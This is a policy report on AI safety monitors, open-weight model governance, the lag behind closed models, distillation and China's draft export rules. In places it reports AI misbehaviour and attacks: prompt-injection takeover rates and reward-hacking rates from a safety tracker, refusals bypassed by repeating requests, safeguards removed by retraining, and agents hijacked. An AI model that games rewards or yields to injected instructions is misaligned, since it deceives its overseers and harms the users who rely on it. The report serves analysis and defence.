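*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), led from Stanford University, grades thirteen companies only on what they disclose. The average score was 40 out of 100, well below the previous year's, according to Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). xAI and the image company Midjourney each got 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history.

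Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers thirteen companies. Seven submitted reports on their own models, and the team prepared the other six itself. Those six included DeepSeek, Alibaba, Mistral and xAI, which shows that not submitting a report does not keep a company out of the assessment. They also included Anthropic, which has the best grade in the AI Safety Index, so refusing to help one monitor is weak evidence that a company is careless.

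Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company prioritises it, not on industry-wide incentives. Results from Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggest that customers matter too. The four companies that sell to businesses earned about five times as many points as the other nine on "upstream" matters, meaning the data, labour and computing that go into a model, perhaps because business buyers ask more questions.

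Concordia AI, the Chinese social enterprise that helped to draft the framework of yellow and red lines, tests the models themselves. Its monitoring platform initially covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control. *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*, which announced the platform, says that developers' own assessments lack common standards and that occasional outside tests don't track change over time. Concordia runs the same kinds of test on Chinese and Western models at regular intervals, so it can compare developers that share no agreement.

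Concordia AI's report for the first quarter of 2026 found that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stalled, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. In August, Concordia reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Some of that rise could reflect a change in method, because Concordia had launched a new version of its monitoring platform about three weeks earlier.

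In November, Concordia published an assessment of a DeepSeek model that DeepSeek itself had commissioned. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed, ran and interpreted the tests, that DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings, and that the two had agreed the fee in advance regardless of the outcome. These are good terms for a paid study, but Concordia was a contractor as well as a monitor, and DeepSeek chose whether a study of this kind would happen at all.

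The newest monitor is Gray Swan, a safety start-up that launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker in December 2026 with 17 benchmarks of how models behave as autonomous agents. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that open-weight models generally did worse than closed ones. In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. Within 15 such attacks, testers took over Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time.

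Such percentages depend heavily on how many tries the attacker gets. If every attack had the same independent chance of success, Nemotron's figure would mean about a 17% chance per attack, and Argon's about 0.16%. A casual tester who tried only one attack might find both models fairly safe.

The tracker also shows that a single grade for a company can obscure differences between its models. Another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, had one of the worst results for reward hacking, which means exploiting a loophole to score well without doing the task. It did so 62.8% of the time, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A customer can learn a good deal from a tracker like this about which model to give access to its email, but can't learn whether Google as a whole is safe.

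Another weakness of monitoring is that a fast-rising developer can be outside the indexes as well as the agreements. Moonshot has no confirmed signatures, and neither the AI Safety Index nor Stanford's 2025 index grades it, although Gray Swan tests its models. Companies were chosen for the AI Safety Index partly from a ranking of models in April 2026. DeepSeek's V4 came out after that choice, so the evidence on DeepSeek concerns an older model, V3.2.

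### Objections to the graders

Some critics distrust the AI Safety Index because of the institute that runs it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic risk, and that several reviewers share its fears. In February 2026 the institute launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation. One of the index's 37 indicators records whether a company has endorsed a statement the institute promotes, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Z.ai's chief executive is the only head of a graded company who signed it.

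The institute's best reply is that it publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so sceptics can grade the companies themselves. But it keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether one harsh reviewer lowered a company's grade. Pessimistic reviewers would probably lower every company's grades without changing the order much. However, including a domain on existential safety favours companies that take the danger seriously enough to write about it. That puts Mistral, which often plays down the danger, at a disadvantage.

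Other monitors have conflicts of interest too. One of the researchers behind Stanford's index took a job at Google in October 2025. The team disclosed this in its paper and said it had finalised the scores before he started. Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself, but it also developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia. Nvidia's model did worst on prompt injection, so the partnership doesn't seem to have biased that result in Nvidia's favour.

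A more serious objection is that Chinese companies often report their safety practices to a regulator, while Western companies tend to publish theirs. The Index tells its reviewers that Chinese developers must register, undergo a security assessment and keep records of their training data, and that fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. If a laboratory has filed a thorough assessment in Chinese that outsiders can't read, a grader may find no evidence of it.

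The institute added this background to make the comparison fairer, and one of the seven reviewers, Yi Zeng, works in Beijing. The institute still rejects the view that compliance is enough, because its reviewers think that leaving extreme risks entirely to the government is "complete passivity". That seems a fair criticism of a company that wants to build very powerful systems. But a grade can't show how much testing the company has done in private. Concordia is better placed to find out, as a monitor that reads Chinese and runs its own tests.

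Mistral complained to Axios that the Index penalises open-weight developers, because businesses that download a model can add the controls they need. The complaint has some merit, because one indicator measures how well a company prevents customers from training the safeguards away, and a developer that publishes its weights can do little about that. But open weights do not explain Mistral's lack of a safety framework or its models' poor results on the safety benchmarks. An open-weight developer can still publish its tests with its model.

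The Index also gives credit for paperwork, so a company could improve its grade by writing better policies without making its models any safer. Half of the indicators for information sharing measure whether a company joined or endorsed something, including the institute's own survey. *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) makes a related criticism, noting that Anthropic, the company with the best grade, was also facing questions about whether the American military had used its technology in an attack that hit a girls' school in Iran. Reviewers did criticise Anthropic's military work, but it is only one of nine indicators in a domain where the company still got the best grade.

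### Does a bad grade change anything?

Monitors can't fine companies, but the Future of Life Institute hopes that making safety practices comparable will put pressure on companies' reputations. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, told Axios that its survey was already influencing discussions inside companies, and cited as evidence that more than half of them now answer it. His position gives him a reason to think so, and recent figures don't show a rise in participation. Five of eight companies took part in December 2025 (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*), and five of nine did in July.

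Meta climbed from sixth to fourth place in the Index after publishing a fuller framework, which is the kind of step the Index recommends. But the Index may not have prompted the change. It notes that companies were updating their frameworks as legal deadlines approached in America and Europe, and that Meta's attitude to risk shifted after a change of leadership. xAI, by contrast, stopped answering the survey.

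DeepSeek decided to pay for an outside assessment within months of receiving a failing grade. This is closer to what monitors hope for, but no public evidence connects the two events. DeepSeek may have been responding to questions the European Commission had sent to Chinese companies in the meantime, or to customers who wanted reassurance. The case of Anthropic's leaked training document is just as ambiguous. Anthropic published a new statement of its model's intended values in January 2026, after an outsider had extracted the earlier text, but it may have planned to do so anyway.

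The clearest case came from journalists at the news site Vox, who reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned unless they signed a promise never to criticise the company. Vox later published the documents. Sam Altman apologised, and within about a week OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the clauses.

OpenAI could dispute little in the documents, the change cost it very little, and the people most likely to be angry were its own staff, whom it could not easily replace. Meeting a demand to hold back a profitable model costs much more. DeepSeek's engineers may also care less than OpenAI's did about a grade from a foreign institute, although they might care about bad test results from Concordia.

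Test results can also influence customers who read them. A hospital that learns a model is easy for attackers to take over has good reason to buy a different one. Attackers can read the same results, and a ranking of models by their weaknesses shows them which to try first. Withholding the details most useful to attackers reduces that danger but makes the findings harder for others to check.

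## What can still be governed once model weights are public?

If monitors find that a hosted model is easy to misuse, its developer can repair it or take it offline. Once the weights are public, the developer can't repair or withdraw the copies that other people hold. Governments and companies can still limit the harm, but mostly through measures aimed at chips, computers and businesses, or by protecting possible victims.

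### What publication ends

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it also loses the power to refuse customers or monitor use, except on its own servers. It may notice when twenty customers of its hosted model each ask for one part of the same attack, but it can't see what people ask the copies they run themselves. This loss is permanent, according to the UK AI Security Institute's post *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, because people can remove the safeguards, share copies, and run them on unmonitored private machines.

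The developer can still attach a licence that forbids some uses. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that such terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, for example, but people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes. Many models also carry licences with few restrictions. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that 81% of Chinese releases above 20 billion parameters, compared with 29% of American ones, carry an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which allows almost any use.

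Once model weights are public, the steps needed to use them can still be governed. Someone has to run the model on hardware, connect it to other software and direct it at a task or a victim, and other people control many of those steps.

### Seven control points

A control point is a place in the chain from chips to users where someone can permit, refuse or set conditions on an activity.

| Control point | Who holds it | Does it need the original developer's consent? | How people get round it |
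|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and rented compute | Chipmakers, data centres, governments that license exports | No | Smuggling, renting abroad, other makers' chips, smaller models |
| Release decision | The developer, or a state that can overrule it | Yes, unless a state intervenes | Another developer releases a similar model |
| Hosting sites | Hugging Face and similar sites | No | Copies on other sites or under new names |
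| Cloud providers | Companies that run the model for customers | No | Running it on private machines |
| Firms that build on the model | Each firm | No | Hiding or renaming the underlying model |
| Public procurement | Governments as buyers | No | The model arrives inside a contractor's product |
| Likely targets | Banks, hospitals, software makers and others | No | Attackers pick the targets that repair slowly |

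Chip controls limit who can train the next model much better than who can run the current one. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 320 gigabytes, so it fits on two of Nvidia's Rubin chips, which hold 288 gigabytes each. People already run smaller models on ordinary computers. The limits on training are also imperfect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. Chinese laboratories have also rented chips in other Asian countries. The US Commerce Department has since tightened its rules on such rentals, and DeepSeek is moving to Huawei's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

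The release decision is the last point at which one party can decide for every later user. A developer can choose options between full release and none, such as a delay. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Vetted security partners tested it in the meantime. But a developer's restraint covers only its own model, and it stops being effective once a rival publishes one that is as capable.

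Hosting sites can remove a model, attach a warning or ask people to identify themselves before downloading. Removal inconveniences casual users, but people who already have the file can upload it elsewhere. The number of variants also makes them hard to review. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 models on Hugging Face that derive from Alibaba's Qwen family. At ten minutes each, one moderator would need more than twelve years of full-time work to check them all.

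Cloud providers can restore much of the control over use that is lost when a model's weights are published. Amazon, Microsoft and specialist firms such as Together AI and Fireworks can offer Chinese open-weight models from their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close accounts. No Chinese laboratory has to agree to this. But customers choose whether to use such a service, and someone planning a crime has a good reason to use private machines. A provider that only rents out a bare machine may not know which model is running on it.

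A firm that builds on a model decides what the model can access. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, says in Hall's *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* that safety increasingly depends on the whole system around a model, including its permissions and the isolated environment in which it runs. These precautions work regardless of who made the model, but a firm's customers may not know which model it uses. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that Anysphere, the company behind the coding tool Cursor, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 and only later disclosed that it had built it on Moonshot's Kimi. The AI Act does little about small modifications because, as Gomes points out, only a significant modification gives the modifier a provider's duties, and removing safeguards takes far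 less work than that.

Governments can refuse to buy products that contain a particular model. This protects their own systems and may influence suppliers, since a company that wants government contracts may remove the model from its product for all customers rather than maintain two versions. Procurement rules have no effect on attackers, because they don't sell to the government.

The people and organisations that attackers might target are best placed to limit misuse. Once a bank repairs a software flaw, attackers can no longer exploit it with any model, open or closed, Chinese or American. But there are a great many targets, and many lack the staff or money to act quickly. For biological weapons, the equivalent defences are suppliers that screen their orders and public health systems that detect outbreaks early, but governments cannot improve these as quickly as a software company can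 patch a browser.

### Safeguards built in before release

A developer can try to make the weights safer before publishing them, usually by training the model to refuse harmful requests. This training has achieved little against people who control their own copy, because a small amount of further training can undo it. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK institute that existing techniques for resisting such retraining were insufficient and that people could remove the safeguards in minutes.

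In 2026 tests, Britain's AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its evaluations of recent open-weight models. DeepSeek's V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, but testers got past the refusals by repeating the request. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Moonshot's Kimi K3, the model helped with offensive cyber operations without refusing, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

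Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. In principle, this should be more durable than training the model to refuse, because a user has to teach the model something new instead of just removing the refusals. But someone who has the missing material can still add it through further training or in a prompt. Filtering also works better for some dangers than others. A developer can leave out specialised texts on pathogens without making the model much less useful in general, whereas the knowledge needed to attack software is largely the knowledge needed to write and repair it.

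Built-in safeguards work better when the person running the model wants them to work. In CAISI's 2025 tests, as described by the Manhattan Institute, attackers hijacked agents built on DeepSeek's models twelve times as often, on average, as agents built on leading American models. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model. So a careful open-weight developer can protect a hospital from an outsider who hides instructions in its email, but can do little to stop a criminal who downloads the model from removing its safeguards. Well-meaning users can also weaken safeguards by accident. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which ordinary retraining damaged a model's safety behaviour and standard tests didn't always detect the damage.

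### How far behind are open-weight models?

If safeguards don't survive publication, it matters a great deal how long the most dangerous capabilities stay in closed models. Researchers measure this open-weight lag by taking the best open model's score and finding when a closed model first scored at least as high. For example, Moonshot's open Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general capabilities index when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier.

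Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. The four-month estimate may be too low. Epoch notes that 8 points is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. The scores are also imprecise, with a confidence interval of 148 to 159 for Kimi K2.6. The same month, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind.

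The choice of tests explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private tests and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers can prepare for tests they have seen, whether or not they mean to. Private tests may overstate the gap, because people who run them often use outside hosts to protect their questions, and some hosts may run a model badly.

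For cyberattacks, AISI compared models on 70 short tasks and on longer simulated attacks. On the short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The main simulation was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this simulation as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The simulated networks had no defenders watching them, so the results don't show how often a model would break into a network with active defenders.

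Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings, adds a later estimate that the gap is 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks. Tom's Hardware then reported in November a projection that the gap might reach nine months if American companies make their models harder to copy.

| Source | Date | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | About 3 |
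| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 |
| CAISI | May 2026 | General capability, DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| AISI | Mid-2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| Tom's Hardware | November 2026 | Projection if copying becomes harder | Up to 9 |

These figures show no clear trend. AISI saw the cyber gap narrow between 2025 and mid-2026. Epoch's October estimate falls at the top of AISI's range, but the two groups use different tests. All the 2026 measurements in the table are consistent with a lag of four to eight months.

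Price matters as well as time. At advertised prices, a long simulated attack cost AISI's testers about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4 Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about seventy times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

### What defenders can do with the time

AISI calls the lag "preparation time", because defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before everyone has similar tools. Suppose a closed model becomes able to find a certain kind of flaw on 1 January, and defenders start using it at once. If the lag is four months, an open-weight model can do the same on 1 May. If repairs take six months, defenders finish on 1 July, so they are exposed for two months. In general, the exposure is the repair time minus the lag, or zero if the lag is longer.

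With a three-month lag, the hypothetical defenders would be exposed for three months, and with an eight-month lag they would not be exposed at all. Whether they have a problem therefore depends on whether Epoch's or CAISI's May 2026 estimate is used. A two-week delay like Z.ai's would shorten a two-month exposure by a quarter.

The preparation time also depends on who gets access to the closed model. If defenders have to wait two months for access, they finish on 1 September and stay exposed for four months instead of two. Even without that delay, if most organisations install the repairs within six months but a tenth take a year, that tenth is exposed for eight months, and attackers will look for those organisations.

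Defenders can now find software flaws much faster. After getting access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, about as many as in the previous fourteen months combined (CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*). But a fix protects only people who install it. Mozilla normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update (Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, 2026). A developer's blog post, jyn.dev's *a year to fix security*, argues that finding and fixing flaws has become fast and that the hard part is deploying the fixes.

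A published fix can also help attackers by showing them where the flaw was. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Finding flaws faster therefore also carries a risk, because attackers can study each fix and exploit the flaw before users install the update. Software makers can shorten that period by publishing a fix and delivering the update at the same time.

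### If open models depend on copying

In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. Many developers do this legitimately with their own models. The American think tank CNAS (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale extraction of capabilities from American systems through unauthorised access, on behalf of a foreign adversary or companies under its jurisdiction.

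How much Chinese open-weight models rely on copying closed models affects the calculation above. Suppose a closed developer shares a new model only with vetted defenders for its first two months. A follower that learns mainly by copying can't start until the model is public, so the lag grows from four months to six and the defenders finish their repairs in time. A follower that relies on its own research isn't slowed, and the defenders stay exposed for two months. If copying is important, closed developers can therefore delay followers without their consent. But all the closed developers would have to restrict early access, because a follower needs only one capable model to copy.

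There is evidence of large-scale copying. Wildeford and Bearman report in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* that Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which it said had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these companies, so it has an interest in making the accusation. Copying would also help explain how the Chinese companies keep up despite having so little computing power. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

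*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) disputes that copying is the main cause of Chinese progress. It accepts that training a new model on a frontier model's answers is an efficient way to start teaching it to reason, but argues that cutting off access would not seriously hamper the Chinese laboratories. If this is right, guarding closed models more closely would give defenders little extra time.

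Kimi K3's test results hint at the opposite. It scored 32% on a test of developing attacks from known flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, according to CAISI, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's headline suggests that distillation may explain the gap. That would make sense if the American models refuse to demonstrate such attacks, because distillation can copy only what a model outputs. But Moonshot may instead have given cyber skills less attention, and Z.ai deliberately trained GLM-5.3 for them soon afterwards.

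The coming months may not settle the question either. American companies are making copying harder by hiding more of their models' reasoning, but the rules on rented chips have tightened over the same period. Z.ai has already postponed releases for lack of chips, according to a Reuters report cited by Tom's Hardware. If the lag grows to nine months, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

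### American use of Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a report on why American companies use Chinese open-weight models. It has five main findings:

- Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, but much of that use is hard to track.
- Companies choose them for their price, flexibility and near-frontier performance, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
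- Much of the apparent Chinese progress rests on capabilities taken from American models, and American firms help to supply training data.
- China's government backs open-weight distribution as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent.
- The risks grow as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss differences in their behaviour and security.

Republicans chaired both committees, and the investigation did not start from a neutral position. The day the committees sent their first letters in April, John Moolenaar, chair of the China committee, told Jones that Chinese models "introduce hidden vulnerabilities". The report's foreword compares the models to Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later provided $5 billion to remove, and says Beijing is using "stolen intelligence". The Democrats won both chambers that month, so the report's recommendations will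 pass to committees with different chairs in January.

The first two findings are the best supported. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 60% of the American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. OpenRouter's customers shop around between models, so they probably use open-weight models more than American businesses in general do, but OpenRouter can't count models that companies run on their own machines. The committees also took evidence from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which all said they chose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token, although the committees didn't examine the cost of running an open model oneself.

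The last finding is weaker. Uren calls the discussion of specific risks "a bit handwavy", because the report warns of dangers that tests may not detect, which could be true of any AI system. Other sources provide some evidence, much of it collected by the Manhattan Institute, which favours competition with China through American open models. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike found that DeepSeek's R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe flaws when a request mentioned subjects such as Tibet. That is a good reason to check the code, but nobody has publicly shown that a Chinese state agency planted a backdoor in a model. DoorDash told the committees that it already treats all output from its models as untrusted, which is sensible with any model.

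The report's twelve recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and barring the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. A Homeland Security order already excludes DeepSeek's technology from federal civilian agencies. The committees don't propose to stop ordinary companies from using Chinese models. In a July letter to DoorDash, the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner acknowledged that companies had practical reasons for using them.

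These measures would do more to protect Americans who use the models than Americans who are attacked with them. The report's example of an attack is a series of breaches at South Korean banks. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese-built hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. If the banks' own use of AI had nothing to do with the breaches, a ban on buying Chinese models would not have helped them. The United States has less policy on the release of models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models apparently does not cover open ones.

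The committees also want the United States to build its own competitive open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but it could shorten the lag, because American developers have more computing power and would be publishing models they now keep closed. The Manhattan Institute proposes exempting closed developers from antitrust law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would publish capable models on a regular schedule, after independent evaluators had judged each one safe enough. The evaluators could delay a model with dangerous cyber skills until most users had installed the relevant fixes.

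### The dispute over openness

Supporters of open weights have practical reasons as well as principled ones. AISI, which is frank about the dangers, lists several: users can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model to their work and rely on it not to change or disappear, and some kinds of safety research need access to the weights. The risk of a model disappearing became concrete in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its Claude models to any foreign person (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for every customer, whereas a hospital running a downloaded model could have kept using it.

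Advocates of open weights have a favourite example in Hugging Face. When OpenAI's agents attacked it that summer, commercial American models refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so its staff used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. He thinks the industry should not publish dangerous capabilities.

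The Hugging Face case shows that refusals can harm defenders, but it doesn't show that everyone needs the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most capable cyber models to organisations that register, and a defender with such access could have done the same work. But somebody has to decide who qualifies. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to people who study defence, but academics who study attacks have much more trouble getting it. A small firm under attack may also not have time to apply.

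Gomes goes further, arguing that restricting open models can make the world less safe. If people can't get a capable model legitimately, he expects them to turn to unofficial channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can see what they are doing. Restrictions would hurt poorer countries most, since only 39 countries host public cloud regions and many others can get advanced AI only by downloading a model or depending on a foreign company.

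His evidence for displacement is mostly indirect. The smuggling cases concern controls on chips, not models. He also cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools, but those were services anyone could sign up for, so the survey is weak evidence of what people would do if capable weights were hard to find. Even if some people find another model, restriction can still reduce an additive harm such as fraud.

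Gomes makes a stronger point, that retraining can also strip the safeguards from closed models when developers let customers retrain them, so restricting open weights doesn't solve that problem. But a closed developer can inspect the customer's training data and withdraw the altered model, which nobody can do for a private copy of open weights. Gomes proposes building controls into chips to record or limit what runs on them. He recognises that older chips are a difficulty, and for some years they would be an easy way round the controls.

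Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, objects to restriction mainly because he thinks it is futile. He argues that if American developers hold back while capable models are available elsewhere, malicious people will use those, and a few companies will control the most powerful systems. This argument is persuasive for capabilities that open models already have, but much less so for those found only in closed models, where each month of delay gives defenders time to prepare.

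Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of release instead of a choice between open and closed, so that a developer shares a model more widely as evidence of its safety accumulates. They observe that one company can now freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. The tiers face the same weakest-link problem, because they would work only if every developer near the frontier followed them, and the developers of the most capable open-weight models are Chinese.

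## Why did Chinese open-weight developers start to limit releases?

Any scheme for releasing models in stages needs Chinese developers to take part, and in the second half of 2026 several of them began to limit their releases. Z.ai delayed a model, Tencent and Moonshot reduced their models' cyberattack capabilities, Alibaba did not release the weights of its flagship model, and DeepSeek set out in writing when it would withhold weights. Of the five, only Z.ai had signed the Seoul commitments, and it had not published the framework it promised there, so Western agreements do not easily explain the change.

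### From July to December 2026

Some researchers had predicted the limits. Shen (2026) reported in the South China Morning Post on 8 July that they expected Beijing to weigh the risks of open weights more heavily as Chinese models caught up. One of them, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, thought China "may make the same calculation as the US" once open models posed cyber and biological risks close to those of Mythos, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations.

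Eight days later Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it displaced Anthropic's Fable 5 at the top of a widely watched coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). On 17 July, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some listeners took this as an endorsement of open weights regardless of the risk.

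Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, instead concludes from the speech that Beijing wanted both openness and security and had not decided how to balance them. The first of Xi's four views on AI was about openness, but the second was about ensuring "security and controllability", and he closed by asking for better measures against loss of control. The phrase about openness also dates from a 2017 Chinese plan, which came before the debate over the weights of large language models.

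| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 17 July | Xi's speech backs both openness and control |
| August | Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.3 after a security review |
| 16 October | Two ministries publish draft export rules that cover AI models |
| November | Tencent and Moonshot release models with reduced offensive cyber ability; Alibaba's new flagship Qwen comes without weights |
| 3 December | DeepSeek publishes its policy on withholding weights |

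Z.ai used its two-week delay to warn organisations about flaws in their systems. The main evidence for the November changes is an article by Ding and Anderson that Business Standard carried. They report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release and that Moonshot took a similar approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. They give no test scores, so it is hard to tell how much ability the models lost. Alibaba may still let users download smaller versions of the new Qwen, since Ding and Anderson write only that the "full version" is unavailable for download.

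### The draft export rules

Since 2001 China has kept a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions. Of these, 23 concern AI. The law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal counts six of the 23 proposals as bans and 17 as licence requirements.

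A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that used at least 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, has at least two trillion parameters, or has "global leading" capability. Core technology includes the weights, important intermediate versions, source code, architecture and methods for speeding up training or use.

The third condition is the broadest. A model counts as leading if it ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations, and ChinaTalk points out that the ranking can concern overall performance, a special skill, safety, training efficiency, or how often people use the model. The draft doesn't specify which rankings count. A cheap and popular model could therefore need a licence even if ten others are more capable. None of DeepSeek's models had two trillion parameters in October, but ChinaTalk expected the next releases from DeepSeek and Z.ai to pass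 that mark.

Read quickly, this looks like the end of Chinese open weights. The exceptions change the picture, as the Commerce Ministry's published answers to reporters make clear:

| What the company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells foreigners access through an app or API | Outside the rules |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the rules |
| Publishes a new model's weights | Automatic licence |
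| Installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence |
| Installs the full model on a foreign customer's machines | Licence required |
| Exports a banned technology, such as AI that writes and mutates malicious code | Not allowed |

According to the ministry, exporters get an automatic licence more or less when they report the export. Kimi K3 has more than two trillion parameters, but the rules would not apply to it because it is already public. Moonshot would need an automatic licence to publish a successor of the same size, but not if it only sold access.

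The rules, including the exceptions, were still proposals when Jincheng Tongda & Neal described them on 17 November, two days after the comment period closed. But since 16 October, companies have had to register before exporting any of the listed technologies, including exports already under way, and they must do so until the final catalogue comes into force. Registration applies when a company transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. According to ChinaTalk, no earlier revision of the catalogue came with interim registration.

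It is less clear whether a developer has to register before posting weights online. An open licence permits foreigners to use the technology, and the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-sourcing, according to ChinaTalk. The ministry leaves exporters to judge whether they are covered. A cautious company would register, so the ministry would know about a release beforehand, which it can't count on today.

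Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the outflow, but is not doing so. This seems right, because automatic licences place almost no burden on developers, but the ministry that issues them can later stop granting them automatically.

### When DeepSeek will withhold weights

DeepSeek has published a summary of its policy for managing AI systemic risk. The company describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 钛媒体's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control over AI.

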